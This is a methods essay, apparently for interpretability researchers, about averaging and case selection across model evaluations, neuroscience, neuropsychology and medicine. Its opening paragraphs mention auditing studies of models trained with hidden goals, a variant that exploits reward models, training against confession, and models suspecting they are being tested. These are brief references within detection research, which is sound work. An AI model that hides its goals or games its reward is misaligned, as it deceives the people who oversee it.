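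This exception is reasonable, but the negative result should still count against the tools to some extent. Anthropic uses them in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, to support statements such as that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission. In their blog summary, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it considered doing so illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" unless an intervention supports them.

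A low score may also reflect how the agent uses the tool rather than the tool itself. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the option of making the target continue raw text, but the agent didn't use it in two thirds of its attempts, and its success rate stayed at about 35%. The same technique reached 58% when a second model wrote varied openings for the agent. This explanation is less likely for CHIVE, because Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve the instructions, but it is still possible.

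Benchmarks also have selection effects. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that look inside a model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool helped agents uncover the hidden goal of the Haiku variant that exploits reward models, but the same kind of tool gave no benefit in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted goal stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. If so, scores on planted behaviour are a poor guide to performance on natural behaviour, and the reverse may also be true.

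### A fair score for an exploratory tool

An average over every case can hide the value of a tool that researchers use to look for occasional surprises. Suppose a tool settles 2% of CHIVE's claims and doesn't help with the rest. Opus was wrong on about 26% of claims without any tool, so the tool would correct about 0.5% of its answers (0.02 × 0.26), or 7 of 1,294. If the tool also changed 130 other answers at random, chance alone would typically shift the number of correct answers by about 11, so the average would probably not reveal the benefit.

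Such a tool is still worth having if its users can recognize the outputs that matter. Researchers could test this by having the agent mark the outputs it finds unusually specific or surprising before it learns whether the claim is true. They would then compare its accuracy on the marked claims with that of an agent that read only the conversation. Marking the outputs in advance would allow selection without rewarding hindsight.

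When nobody can know the right answer, researchers can still check whether a tool's readings change in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, and the tool reported suspicion less often or equally often in all of them. Several of the differences were within sampling error, and the check cannot show how strongly the model suspected a test. But a tool that produced plausible remarks at random would be unlikely to pass the check consistently.

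The fairest measure of a tool's value for discovery may be the time needed for each confirmed finding. Two groups of investigators could study the same randomly chosen behaviours, one with the tool and one without, and write down their hypotheses before anyone tests them. Suppose each hypothesis takes an hour to test, and one in 10 proves correct with the tool and one in 30 without it. A confirmed finding then takes 10 hours of testing on average instead of 30. The tool would be worth using even though nine in 10 of its suggestions are wrong, as long as reading its output takes less than the 20 hours saved per finding.

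## Misleading averages and selected neurons in neuroscience

Neurons communicate by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses whose timing varies even when an animal sees the same thing twice. Neuroscientists therefore usually repeat a trial many times and average the firing rate. For decades they also recorded mostly one cell at a time and chose which cells to study. Averaging and selection have misled them in much the same ways as they mislead language model researchers.

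### A model neuron built from averages

In the ganglion that controls a crab's stomach, researchers can identify the same neuron in every animal, and it fires in the same pattern. Its conductances, which measure how easily each kind of ion crosses the cell's membrane, vary much more. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) reports three potassium conductances for one neuron of this type in each of 22 crabs. The largest values were about three to four times the smallest.

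People who simulate a neuron normally set each conductance to its mean. Golowasch and colleagues tested this practice on simulated neurons because they could know every value exactly. They created 2,000 simulated neurons with random values for five conductances, and 164 of these fired one spike per burst. A neuron built from the averages of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. Of 500 more neurons with conductances within one standard deviation of those averages, only 28% fired one spike per burst.

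Two of the five conductances explain most of this (values in millisiemens per square centimetre):

| Simulated neuron | Sodium | Potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sodium, low potassium | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Low sodium, high potassium | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Close to the midpoint of these two | 229 | 60 | more than 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike in a burst, a neuron needs enough potassium current to reset after the first spike and enough sodium current to produce the second. A one-spike neuron is low in at least one of these currents, so on a plot of potassium against sodium, these neurons form an L. Their average lies in the empty space between the two arms.

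The mean of points in a region is certain to lie in that region only if the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Points spaced evenly around a circle are an extreme case, because their mean is the centre, which is not on the circle. The mean can also fall outside any other curved set of working combinations. Measurement error does not cause this, so more data would make the estimate of the mean more precise without bringing it into the set.

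Neither conductance on its own divided the 164 neurons into two groups, so a common check for a misleading mean, looking for two separate peaks in the data, would have failed. The L appears only when researchers measure both conductances in the same cell and plot one against the other. Measuring sodium in some cells and potassium in others would show only that both tend to be low.

Averaging did work for the neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst. For example, a model neuron with the average conductances of the two-spike neurons also fired two spikes. Golowasch and colleagues say they do not know how often averaging fails in complex systems, and one simulation cannot establish that. They also drew each conductance independently, whereas neurons in real crabs may occupy only part of the L-shaped region.

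The variation between animals is real, however. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) point out that averaging treats it as "experimental noise". Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, reports two- to sixfold differences between animals in the properties of identified neurons. In crabs, the stomach rhythms all look normal at 11°C but break down differently in each animal at high temperatures, as one would expect if different sets of conductances produce similar behaviour.

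Marder also warns that averages over people can mislead. A brain-imaging study may find two active areas in its group average when some participants used one area and the rest used the other. The average describes a pattern that no participant had, like a language-model circuit that merges two mechanisms. But she adds that means "often do reflect the properties of the individuals", so this risk doesn't justify distrusting every average.

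Marder's review also describes the opposite mistake. Early researchers of neural circuits assumed that one clear example of a connection between two identified neurons would hold in general. Marder suspects that some wiring diagrams from 60 or 70 years ago included connections seen only once or twice. One good recording shows that a connection exists in one animal, but a single recording would show the connection half the time even if only half of all animals had it.

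### A ramp that no trial shows

Averaging over time can create a pattern just as averaging over cells can. Suppose a signal jumps from 0 to 1 once per trial, at a time T that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. By time t, the jump has happened on a fraction t of the trials, so the average is

mean(t) = 1 × P(T ≤ t) + 0 × P(T > t) = t

The average across trials is a smooth ramp, although the signal on any one trial is always 0 or 1. A signal that climbs gradually on each trial can have exactly the same average.

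The variance between trials can help to distinguish the two. For the jumping signal it is t(1 − t), which is largest when half the trials have jumped. If the signal instead drifts upwards while wandering at random, the variance keeps growing in proportion to time. The last column assumes that it reaches 0.25 at the end:

| Time | Average in both cases | Variance if trials jump | Variance if trials drift and wander |
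|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The variance rises in both cases during the first half of the interval, so rising variance early in a trial does not rule out jumps.

With real neurons, researchers see only the spikes and have to infer the underlying firing rate. A neuron that fires 20 times per second averages one spike per 50-millisecond window, but if its spikes are random, 37% of those windows contain none. A jump in the rate and a gradual rise can therefore look much the same on a single trial.

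### The dispute over monkey parietal cortex

This ambiguity led to a long dispute about how monkeys make decisions. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together to the left or right, and reports their direction by looking at one of two targets. Researchers record from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex. Each neuron has a response field, the region of space to which it responds. If one target lies in that region, the neuron's average firing rate ramps up before the monkey chooses that target, and it ramps faster when the motion is stronger.

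The usual explanation, drift-diffusion, is that the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and that the neurons represent the running total. Averaging over trials preserves the upward drift but removes the noise that is supposed to explain why the monkey's choices and response times vary.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, proposed that the ramp was an artefact of averaging. They fitted two models to the spikes of 40 LIP neurons. In one, the firing rate drifted noisily up to a limit, and in the other it jumped once to a higher or lower level. The jumping model fitted 31 of the neurons better. It also reproduced the variance between trials much better, and the direction of the inferred jump predicted the monkey's choice better than the spike count did.

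They published pictures in which they lined up the trials by the inferred time of the jump, and the ramp turned into a sharp step. But they acknowledged that these pictures could not rule out ramps. Lining up noisy trials at the point where each looks most like a jump tends to produce a jump in the average, whatever the neurons did. Their argument therefore depended on comparing the models.

In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016), Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues argued that this comparison was unfair. The trials lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkey probably used only about 70 to 310 milliseconds of the motion, perhaps starting at a different moment each time. The jumping model allowed the time of the jump to vary, while the drifting model had to start at a fixed time.

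They also cited other experiments. If a jump marked the end of a decision, averaging trials aligned to the monkey's response should reveal it, but the average still ramped. In a task that presented evidence as a sequence of shapes, neurons changed their firing rate several times within a trial. Later shapes also kept their effect, which they should have lost if many neurons had already made their only jump. In their *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016), Latimer and colleagues called such points "not germane" to their finding that jumps described the recorded spikes better. That is a fair defence of the statistical result, but not of the broader claim about how LIP neurons behave during decisions.

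The most damaging objection came from Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016). In *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, they noticed that the drifting model's firing rate could settle at an upper limit but not at a low, nonzero one. When the evidence favoured the other target, the model's rate drifted towards zero. Real LIP neurons instead level off at around 10 spikes per second, so every late spike counted against the model.

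Zylberberg and Shadlen demonstrated the problem with simulated neurons whose signals they knew to be gradual. The original software correctly classified 31 of 32 simulated datasets, but it strongly favoured jumps after they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same gradual signals. The results from the real neurons are consistent with this. The drifting model fitted better for five of the nine neurons whose low rate was below 2 spikes per second, but for only four of the other 31.

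Latimer and colleagues had checked their method on simulated data before using it. They missed the flaw because they generated the simulated data with the same drifting model, which never produced the late spikes that caused the problem. A test on simulated data can validate a method only for data that resemble the simulation.

The two sides then came closer to agreement. In *No cause for pause* (2017), Latimer, Huk and Pillow added a baseline to the drifting model and found that each model now fitted about half of the neurons better. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019), Zoltowski et al. also found a roughly even split using an improved drifting model, but for many neurons that model fitted only with a large amount of random wandering. A signal that wanders strongly enough can change almost as suddenly as one that jumps, so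 the two kinds of behaviour may be less distinct than their labels suggest.

Single trials can be just as ambiguous elsewhere in the brain. Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues (2021), in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice that had to judge when to lick for a reward. A ramp was the better fit for about half of the trials, and a step was the better fit for the other half. If the signal stepped, its variance across trials should peak when half the trials have stepped, but the variance fell steadily until the mouse moved. When the researchers aligned trials by the best-fitting step, they found a brief blip on top of a continuing ramp. These results favour ramps in mouse dopamine signals, but they do not show what LIP neurons do in monkeys.

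### Recording many neurons at once

New probes let researchers average over neurons within one trial instead of averaging over trials. If 20 neurons carry the same signal and their noise is independent, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5 (√20). *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time in two monkeys. For each session, it computed a weighted sum of the neurons' activity and followed that sum through individual decisions.

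On single trials the weighted sum meandered, and its values gradually spread out across trials, much as drift-diffusion predicts. The researchers obtained similar traces from a standard analysis that does not look for ramps, and from a plain average of the neurons whose response fields covered one of the targets. They needed these checks because they had chosen the weights to approximate a straight ramp, which could have created the result.

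Among trials with the same motion, the monkey was also more likely to choose the corresponding target, and chose it faster, when the sum was higher early in the trial. The sum at 550 milliseconds accounted for much of what earlier values had predicted, as expected if the signal is a running total. This is stronger evidence than the rising variance, which jumps could also have produced early in a trial.

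The study shows gradual accumulation in the population, but it does not fully rule out jumps in single neurons. Latimer and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that neurons might jump at different times within the same trial. If 20 neurons jumped independently at random times, about 10, give or take two, would have jumped by the middle of the trial, and their sum would climb gradually. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, accept this possibility but doubt that it would matter for behaviour. It would still matter for understanding how the cells produce the running total.

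A single decision may also involve both gradual and sudden changes. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* uses a model in which neurons first represent accumulating evidence and then all switch to a different mode when the evidence reaches a limit.

Gradual trials and trials with jumps both predict a ramp in the average. The formula for the average therefore showed that the ramp was not evidence for gradual trials, but it gave no evidence for jumps either. A suspected averaging artefact still has to be shown in the individual trials. In LIP, the population turned out to behave much as the average had suggested.

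### Learning curves

An average learning curve can misrepresent how individual animals learn. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) compared group and individual curves from several standard experiments on animal learning. The group averages rose gradually, but individual animals often went abruptly from hardly responding to responding almost as much as they ever would.

Suppose five animals each go from 0% to 100% in a single session, one each in sessions 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. The group average reaches 60% by session 4, 80% by session 6 and 100% only in session 10. No animal slowed down, but the average looks like rapid early learning that then slows. The slope of the curve depends on how much the animals differ in when they start to respond, not on how quickly any of them improves. A drug that made their starting times more alike would steepen the curve even if the average starting time stayed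 the same.

This artefact is easier to demonstrate than the one proposed for LIP, because a session can contain many responses from the same animal. Researchers can plot each animal's performance directly instead of inferring a hidden rate from a few spikes. They still need to avoid aligning the curves at their steepest points, because that can make random variation look like a jump.

### Which neurons get recorded

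Accurate descriptions of individual neurons can still mislead if researchers recorded an unrepresentative sample. Olshausen and Field's *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005) raised this problem for the primary visual cortex. Electrodes pick up large cells more easily than small ones, and cells that fire often more easily than quiet ones. A researcher who advances an electrode by hand until a cell responds to the stimulus adds a further bias.

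Suppose 10% of the cells in an area respond strongly to simple patterns, and researchers record 80% of those but only 10% of the rest. Responsive cells then make up 47% of the sample (0.08 / 0.17). Recording ten times as many cells in the same way would give the same wrong percentage with a smaller margin of error.

Research on LIP shows how much selection can matter. Latimer and colleagues analysed 40 neurons that were highly selective for the monkey's choice and ramped on average. This sample was sensible for studying what underlies a ramp, but it could not show how common such neurons are. In earlier studies, researchers had found a suitable neuron and then placed a target in its response field. Steinemann and colleagues instead recorded whatever neurons the probe reached and identified their response fields afterwards. On average, only 14.5% of the neurons had response fields that covered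 the target on the side of space opposite the recording site. These neurons also fired less than those in the earlier studies, probably because many of their response fields barely overlapped the target.

The earlier researchers had still selected the right cells for studying the decision. A simple average of this small group predicted the monkey's choices and response times almost as well as a weighted sum of all the recorded neurons. Analyses of the whole population did not identify the group, and a neuron's weight in the sum was a poor predictor of whether it belonged to it. Selecting neurons had distorted the picture of LIP as a whole, but it had helped researchers find cells that a more inclusive analysis could have missed.

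Newer probes remove much of the experimenter's choice about which neurons to record. Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, describe a probe with 4,416 recording sites, of which 384 can operate at once. By switching between groups of sites, they recorded 3,029 neurons in several visual areas during one session. In a smaller recording, 202 of 446 neurons had a well-defined receptive field (the part of the visual scene to which a neuron responds), so a researcher who kept only those neurons would have discarded more than half.

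Trautmann and colleagues call this "unbiased mapping". The choice among cells that the probe detects is unbiased, but a probe cannot detect a neuron that stays silent. When they compared how many neurons their probes found over repeated sessions, they counted only those that fired more than three times per second. Interpretability researchers can avoid this bias because they can read every activation in a model, including the zeros, though their tools for finding features also miss some.

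## How neuropsychology, medicine and biology use cases and groups

Neuropsychologists study people with brain damage to learn how the undamaged mind works, and some of their main discoveries began with one patient. *The Value of Patient Registries to Advance Basic and Translational Research* cites H.M., whose case showed that the medial temporal lobes are needed to remember facts and events, and Phineas Gage, whose injury linked the frontal lobes to social behaviour. Critics objected that such patients are too unusual for the findings to generalize. In the 1980s, other researchers objected just as strongly to studying patients in groups.

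### The argument against averaging patients

Alfonso Caramazza and Michael McCloskey argued in 1988 that only single-patient studies can support conclusions about the normal mind. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A patient's performance depends on the normal system and on what the injury did to it.
2. Nobody chooses what a stroke destroys, so researchers can find out which mental process a patient has lost only by testing that patient.
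3. Averaging patients' scores makes sense only if they have all lost the same process.
4. To establish this, researchers must first test each patient thoroughly. By then they already have the evidence they need, and the average adds nothing.

Suppose one patient scores 90% on understanding words and 30% on repeating them, and another scores 30% and 90%. They average 60% on both tasks, which suggests a moderate, general impairment that neither patient has. This can happen even when patients share a diagnosis, because they can have the same symptom for different reasons.

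The argument itself assumes that the patient's mind worked the same way as other people's before the injury, an assumption neuropsychologists call universality. Without it, a patient's results would be evidence only about that patient.

In one defense of group studies, *The case against the case against group studies*, Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989) rejected the claim that only single patients are informative. They considered the choice between single patients and groups unproductive and asked instead how researchers can best form useful abstractions. Single-patient studies also rely on abstraction. A patient's naming score of 60% is an average over many pictures, and the patient may have failed on different pictures for different reasons.

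Researchers often combine patients whose brain damage has different causes, because they cannot find enough with the same one. *The impact of different aetiologies on the cognitive performance of frontal patients* (Cipolotti, Healy and colleagues, 2015) later defended this practice with data. It compared 100 people with frontal lobe damage from strokes or from one of three types of tumour, found no significant differences between the four groups on five tests, and concluded that combining such patients is justified. With only 20 to 29 patients in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences. More importantly, similar averages for stroke and tumour patients do not show that the stroke patients resemble one another, which was Caramazza and McCloskey's concern.

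### Dissociations

Single patients are most useful as counterexamples. A patient who does very badly on one task and normally, or much better, on another shows a dissociation. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, explains that this alone does not prove that the tasks use different processes, because the failed task may simply be harder, so that any general loss of ability affects it first. A second patient with the opposite pattern completes a double dissociation and rules out this explanation, because the two tasks cannot each be harder than the other.

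A dissociation in a single patient, where one ability is impaired and a related one is intact, can be strong evidence against a causal explanation. People who can no longer read invented words such as "blint" aloud after brain damage usually also struggle with the sounds of speech, for instance when asked to separate the first sound of a spoken word from the rest. Several researchers concluded that the problem with sounds causes the problem with reading. *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Nickels, Howard and Best, 2012) describes two patients who were equally poor at handling sounds. One read invented words badly, as expected, but the other, known as H.B., read them with normal speed and accuracy.

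The case of H.B. refutes the claim that difficulty with sound tasks necessarily causes the reading problem, though it may still contribute in other people. The cause could also run the other way, since people use their knowledge of spelling to help with sound tasks, and losing it could make them worse at both reading and sound tasks. Nickels and colleagues add that a dissociation has to be robust and repeatable, because a patient may have had a bad day or found another way to do the task.

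Even a double dissociation does not prove that the brain has a separate part for each task. In 1995, David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that read words through their meaning. Some damage mainly affected concrete words such as "table" and other damage mainly abstract words such as "truth", although no part of the network was dedicated to either.

Striking dissociations are also rare. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Acquired Language Disorders*, most people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, have a mixture of problems. Someone who read only the famous case studies would think brain damage is much more selective than it usually is.

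### One patient against ten controls

To call a patient impaired, researchers need to know how healthy people perform, and they often have only a few to compare with. Suppose ten healthy controls have a mean score of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the patient scores 70, three standard deviations below the mean. Only 1 healthy person in 740 would score that low if the mean and standard deviation for all healthy people were exactly 100 and 10, but ten controls give only estimates of those values.

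John Crawford and David Howell proposed a test in 1998 that corrects for this:

t = (x − mean) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

Here x is the patient's score, and the mean and the standard deviation s come from n controls. The correction combines two sources of variation. Healthy people's scores vary with variance s², and the mean of n controls has a sampling variance of s²/n, which adds up to s²(n + 1)/n. In the example:

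t = (70 − 100) / (10 × √1.1) ≈ −2.86

Researchers compare this with a t distribution with n − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom, which also allows for the uncertainty in s. About 0.9% of healthy people, or 1 in 106, would score this low. The patient still looks impaired, but such a score is about seven times as common as it first seemed. Researchers still use this kind of test. In 2026, *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia* used it to compare individual people who have difficulty recognizing faces with healthy controls.

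Applying the test to two tasks separately can create false dissociations. With these ten controls and a one-sided 5% threshold, any score below about 81 counts as impaired. A patient who scores 80 on one task and 82 on another would be "impaired" on the first and "normal" on the second, although the scores barely differ. Researchers have to test the difference between the two scores to claim a dissociation.

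### The case series

In 1993, McCloskey asked what purpose combining patients' data would serve once researchers had examined each patient individually. In *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology*, Schwartz and Dell (2010) answer that some patterns are visible only across patients. They recommend the case series, in which researchers give the same tests to a sample of related patients, usually ten or more, and try to explain why the scores vary.

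Their example concerns mistakes in naming pictures. Shown a picture of a cat, some patients mostly say a related word such as "dog", while others mostly produce a nonword such as "dat". Comparing one patient of each kind suggests two separate impairments, one in finding the word and one in assembling its sounds. In a series of 21 patients, however, Dell, Schwartz and others found in 1997 that mildly affected patients mainly made related-word errors, while severely affected patients produced many nonwords. Different amounts of the same damage could therefore explain much of the contrast. This trend did not hold for some patients in a larger series in 2006, who named pictures poorly but produced far fewer nonwords than expected for their severity, so the researchers revised their explanation.

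A case series can describe patients along several dimensions instead of sorting them into types. Butler, Lambon Ralph and Woollams (2014), in *Capturing multidimensionality in stroke aphasia*, tested 31 people whose aphasia ranged from minimal to severe, and reduced 17 scores per person to three independent dimensions: speech sounds, meaning, and general reasoning and control. They compare the usual diagnoses to colour names. "Pink" is a handy label for a region of colours, but the amounts of red, green and blue describe a colour more exactly.

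Nickels and colleagues support the case series but want researchers to test every patient more fully. Schwartz and Dell note that in practice researchers tend to reserve extra tests for patients who depart from the general trend. If extra tests show that one such patient has poor hearing, researchers can't tell whether this explains the departure unless they also test the hearing of the patients who fit the trend, many of whom may have poor hearing too.

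The choice of patients also limits a study's conclusions. One study that linked reading problems to problems with speech sounds recruited people because of their reading problems, so it would have excluded H.B., who read normally. Nickels and colleagues argue that researchers testing whether one impairment causes another should also recruit people who have the supposed cause, whether or not they show the effect.

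In *Advantages of the multiple case series approach*, Towgood, Meuwese and colleagues (2009) analysed the same data as a group comparison and as a series of individual cases. They gave 21 autistic adults and 22 matched controls tests that produced 77 measures. The group averages differed at the 5% level on six measures, about two more than expected by chance. None of the six differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On 24 measures, however, the autistic participants' scores were more spread out than the controls' scores were on any measure. Many autistic participants did exceptionally well on some tests and very badly on others, and such differences largely cancel in a group average.

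But individual profiles also need a baseline. Towgood and colleagues counted a score as impaired if it was more than two standard deviations worse than the control average. By the Crawford and Howell formula, with 22 controls, about 3% of healthy people would fall below that line on any one measure. Over 77 measures, a typical healthy person would have two or three impaired scores and as many exceptional ones, so a mixture of both is weak evidence that a profile is unusual. The wide spread on 24 measures is stronger evidence, although a second group of healthy people would probably also exceed the controls' widest range on a few measures.

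### Counting individuals

Researchers usually test whether the average effect in a population differs from zero, which doesn't show how common the effect is. In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) propose testing each person separately and then estimating the proportion of the population in whom the same test would detect a real effect.

The estimate has to allow for false positives. Let γ be this proportion and α the test's false positive rate. The expected share of positive results is then γ + (1 − γ)α. If k of n people test positive, setting k/n equal to this expression and solving for γ gives the simplest estimator:

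estimated prevalence = (k/n − α) / (1 − α)

If 24 of 30 people show an effect and the false positive rate is 5%, the estimated prevalence is (0.80 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 79%. Ince and colleagues calculate that, if every prevalence was equally likely beforehand, there is a 96% probability that the true value lies between 61% and 91%.

An average can miss effects that this method finds. In one of their simulations, some people had positive effects and others had negative ones, and the population average was zero. Individual tests still detected an effect in 32 of 50 people, giving an estimated prevalence of 62%. In another simulation, two groups had the same average effect of 4. Everyone in the first group had an effect of roughly that size, while in the second group a quarter had effects of about 16 and the rest had almost none. A comparison of the averages found no significant difference, but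 the estimated prevalences differed by 61 percentage points.

The number of people found to show an effect depends on how well researchers can test each person. *Heterogeneity in semantic priming effect with a lexical decision task* reports a study of stroke patients who had to recognize words. As a group, they responded faster after a related word when the interval between the two words was long enough. Individual tests detected this effect in only 3 of 17 patients, which gives an estimated prevalence of 13%, assuming a 5% false positive rate. But many of the other patients also showed a difference in the expected direction, and the individual tests may not have had enough data to detect a small effect. The 13% is therefore an estimate of how many patients would pass this test, and the effect itself could be much more common.

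### Case reports and trials

Medicine separates the roles of cases and groups more clearly. A case report describes something unexpected in one patient or a handful. In 2001, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke defended case reports, arguing that their high sensitivity to novelty makes them good at revealing new diseases and unforeseen effects of treatment. They also produce false alarms, so doctors need other studies to find out which suspicions are correct.

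In June 1981, American doctors reported that five young men had developed a form of pneumonia that rarely affects previously healthy people. This was the first official report of AIDS. Five cases were enough to cause alarm because doctors would have expected almost none. Five reports of headaches in people taking a new drug would be very weak evidence that the drug caused them, because headaches are common. A case report is therefore most persuasive when doctors already know how often the event occurs without the suspected cause.

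Doctors measure a treatment's effect with randomized trials, which compare groups that differ only by chance and in the treatment they receive. Nickels and colleagues point out that a positive result means the treatment works on average, not that it helps every patient. Speelman and McGann (2016), in *Challenges to Mean-Based Analysis in Psychology*, ask how likely the therapy with the better average is to be the best one for a clinician's next client, which the trial's average does not show.

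Looking at individual outcomes does not fully solve the problem, because each patient in an ordinary trial receives only one of the treatments, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done on the other. Differences in outcome may also have nothing to do with the treatment. Nickels and colleagues describe a series of people with aphasia whose naming scores after an exercise ranged from 13% to 88%, but they found no significant difference in how much the exercise had helped each person. Doctors can sometimes run an n-of-1 trial, in which they switch one patient repeatedly between treatments in random order. This works best for stable conditions and for treatments whose effects wear off quickly.

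### Representative images

Cell biologists often print one microscope image as "representative" of many. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a researcher photographs 30 areas of treated cells and 30 of untreated cells. If the paper shows the brightest treated area and the dimmest untreated one, the two will typically differ in brightness by about four standard deviations, and two genuine photographs will make the drug appear to have a large effect.

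The *Journal of Cell Biology* forbids authors to enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce specific features within an image, but a researcher could obey that rule and still choose the most flattering area to show. The *Nature* journals go further and require authors who show a representative image to state how many times they repeated the experiment independently with similar results. Authors also state on the journals' reporting form whether they used randomization and blinding.

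Laboratory researchers can guard against selecting favorable images by photographing areas chosen at random or from a fixed grid. Someone who does not know which cells received the drug then measures the images, and the researchers plot all the measurements beside the published picture. Readers can judge the effect from the plot and use the picture to see what the measured property looks like. Marking the picture's value on the plot would show whether it is typical. A statement that three repeats gave "similar results" is less informative than the plot, because the researchers decide what counts as similar.

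Biologists also distinguish the number of cells from the number of experiments. Measuring 300 cells from one dish gives a precise result for that dish, but an accident in preparing the dish could have affected every cell in it. To learn whether the result holds more widely, biologists need to repeat the measurements on separately prepared dishes.

### What carries over to neural networks

The rules about selecting cases apply to language models almost unchanged. For example, a researcher who studies only prompts that a model answers correctly can miss counterexamples, just as one who studied only poor readers would have missed H.B. Random selection, blinded judgement and using the same tests for every case help for the same reasons as in biology, and they are usually easier to carry out.

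Other rules exist because patients are scarce and their injuries are accidental. Damasceno notes that a patient's lesion usually involves several areas of cortex and the white matter beneath them, so it is hard to know which damage caused the problem. In a model, researchers can ablate one attention head, restore it exactly and ablate another. They can also measure an intervention's effect on a single prompt directly by running the prompt with and without it, whereas a medical trial can only compare these outcomes between different people. Researchers can also use many more controls. With 1,000 comparable ablations, Crawford and Howell's correction for small control groups makes almost no difference.

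Researchers can intervene exactly on a model and still misinterpret the result, because other components can compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Plaut's network also shows that selective damage to a neural network does not necessarily reveal a part dedicated to one function.

Caramazza and McCloskey's universality assumption holds in a stronger form within a single model, because every prompt runs through identical weights. But the model may still use different mechanisms for different prompts. Researchers have to test whether it does, just as they have to test what each patient has lost, so the argument against averaging before testing also applies to prompts.

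Prevalence is harder to estimate for prompts than for patients, because a hospital can list everyone it treated for a stroke last year, but nobody can list every prompt that people might give a model. A mechanism could operate on 80% of textbook questions and 20% of questions from users, and both figures would be correct.

Ince and colleagues' estimator assumes independent units, but prompts are often not independent. Suppose researchers generate 1,000 prompts from 15 templates and find a mechanism in 80% of the prompts. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. If prompts from the same template all behave alike, the researchers effectively have 12 successes out of 15, and the plausible range is about 55% to 93%.

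Giving one model a thousand prompts is also more like testing one patient a thousand times than testing a thousand patients. In *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022) suggest that researchers could estimate prevalence across deep neural networks, counting each network as an individual, and point out that prevalence can't be estimated from a single individual. A claim about language models in general therefore needs evidence from several separately trained models. Ten versions adapted from the same original model are not fully independent, much like ten samples from one dish.

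Interpretability researchers do not always need to generalize in this way. Neuropsychologists studied H.B. mainly to learn about other people's minds, but millions of people may use the same language model, so a finding that holds only for that model can still be important.

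## Designing a study that uses both kinds of evidence

After tracing one input, researchers can find out how far the result extends by taking a measurement across many more inputs. Anthropic's researchers did this in two studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and in earlier work on a much smaller model.

### One sum and 10,000 others

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". In the attribution graph, one path estimates the size of the answer and leads to a feature for sums near 92. In another path, which deals only with last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

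When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the last digit from 9 plus 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest, so they warned against reading much into the exact digits.

They then plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which makes features much easier to label. On 36+59, a feature for "6 plus 9" and a feature for "the sum ends in 5" would both be active. Across all 10,000 sums, the first should be active on 200 and the second on 1,000. The researchers also calculated the direct connections between features that were active on at least ten of the sums. Most of these connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the 36+59 graph.

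A short proof explains why the model needs features for pairs of digits. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly and is active when f(x) + g(y) is positive, where x and y are the numbers. For sums that equal 5:

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. This means the feature is also active on 1+3 or 2+4. It therefore cannot respond only to sums of 5, and the model needs an intermediate step.

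The plots show when features are active, but they don't show how many sums Haiku depends on them for. To measure that, the researchers could have suppressed the "6 plus 9" feature on all 200 relevant sums and on a comparison set.

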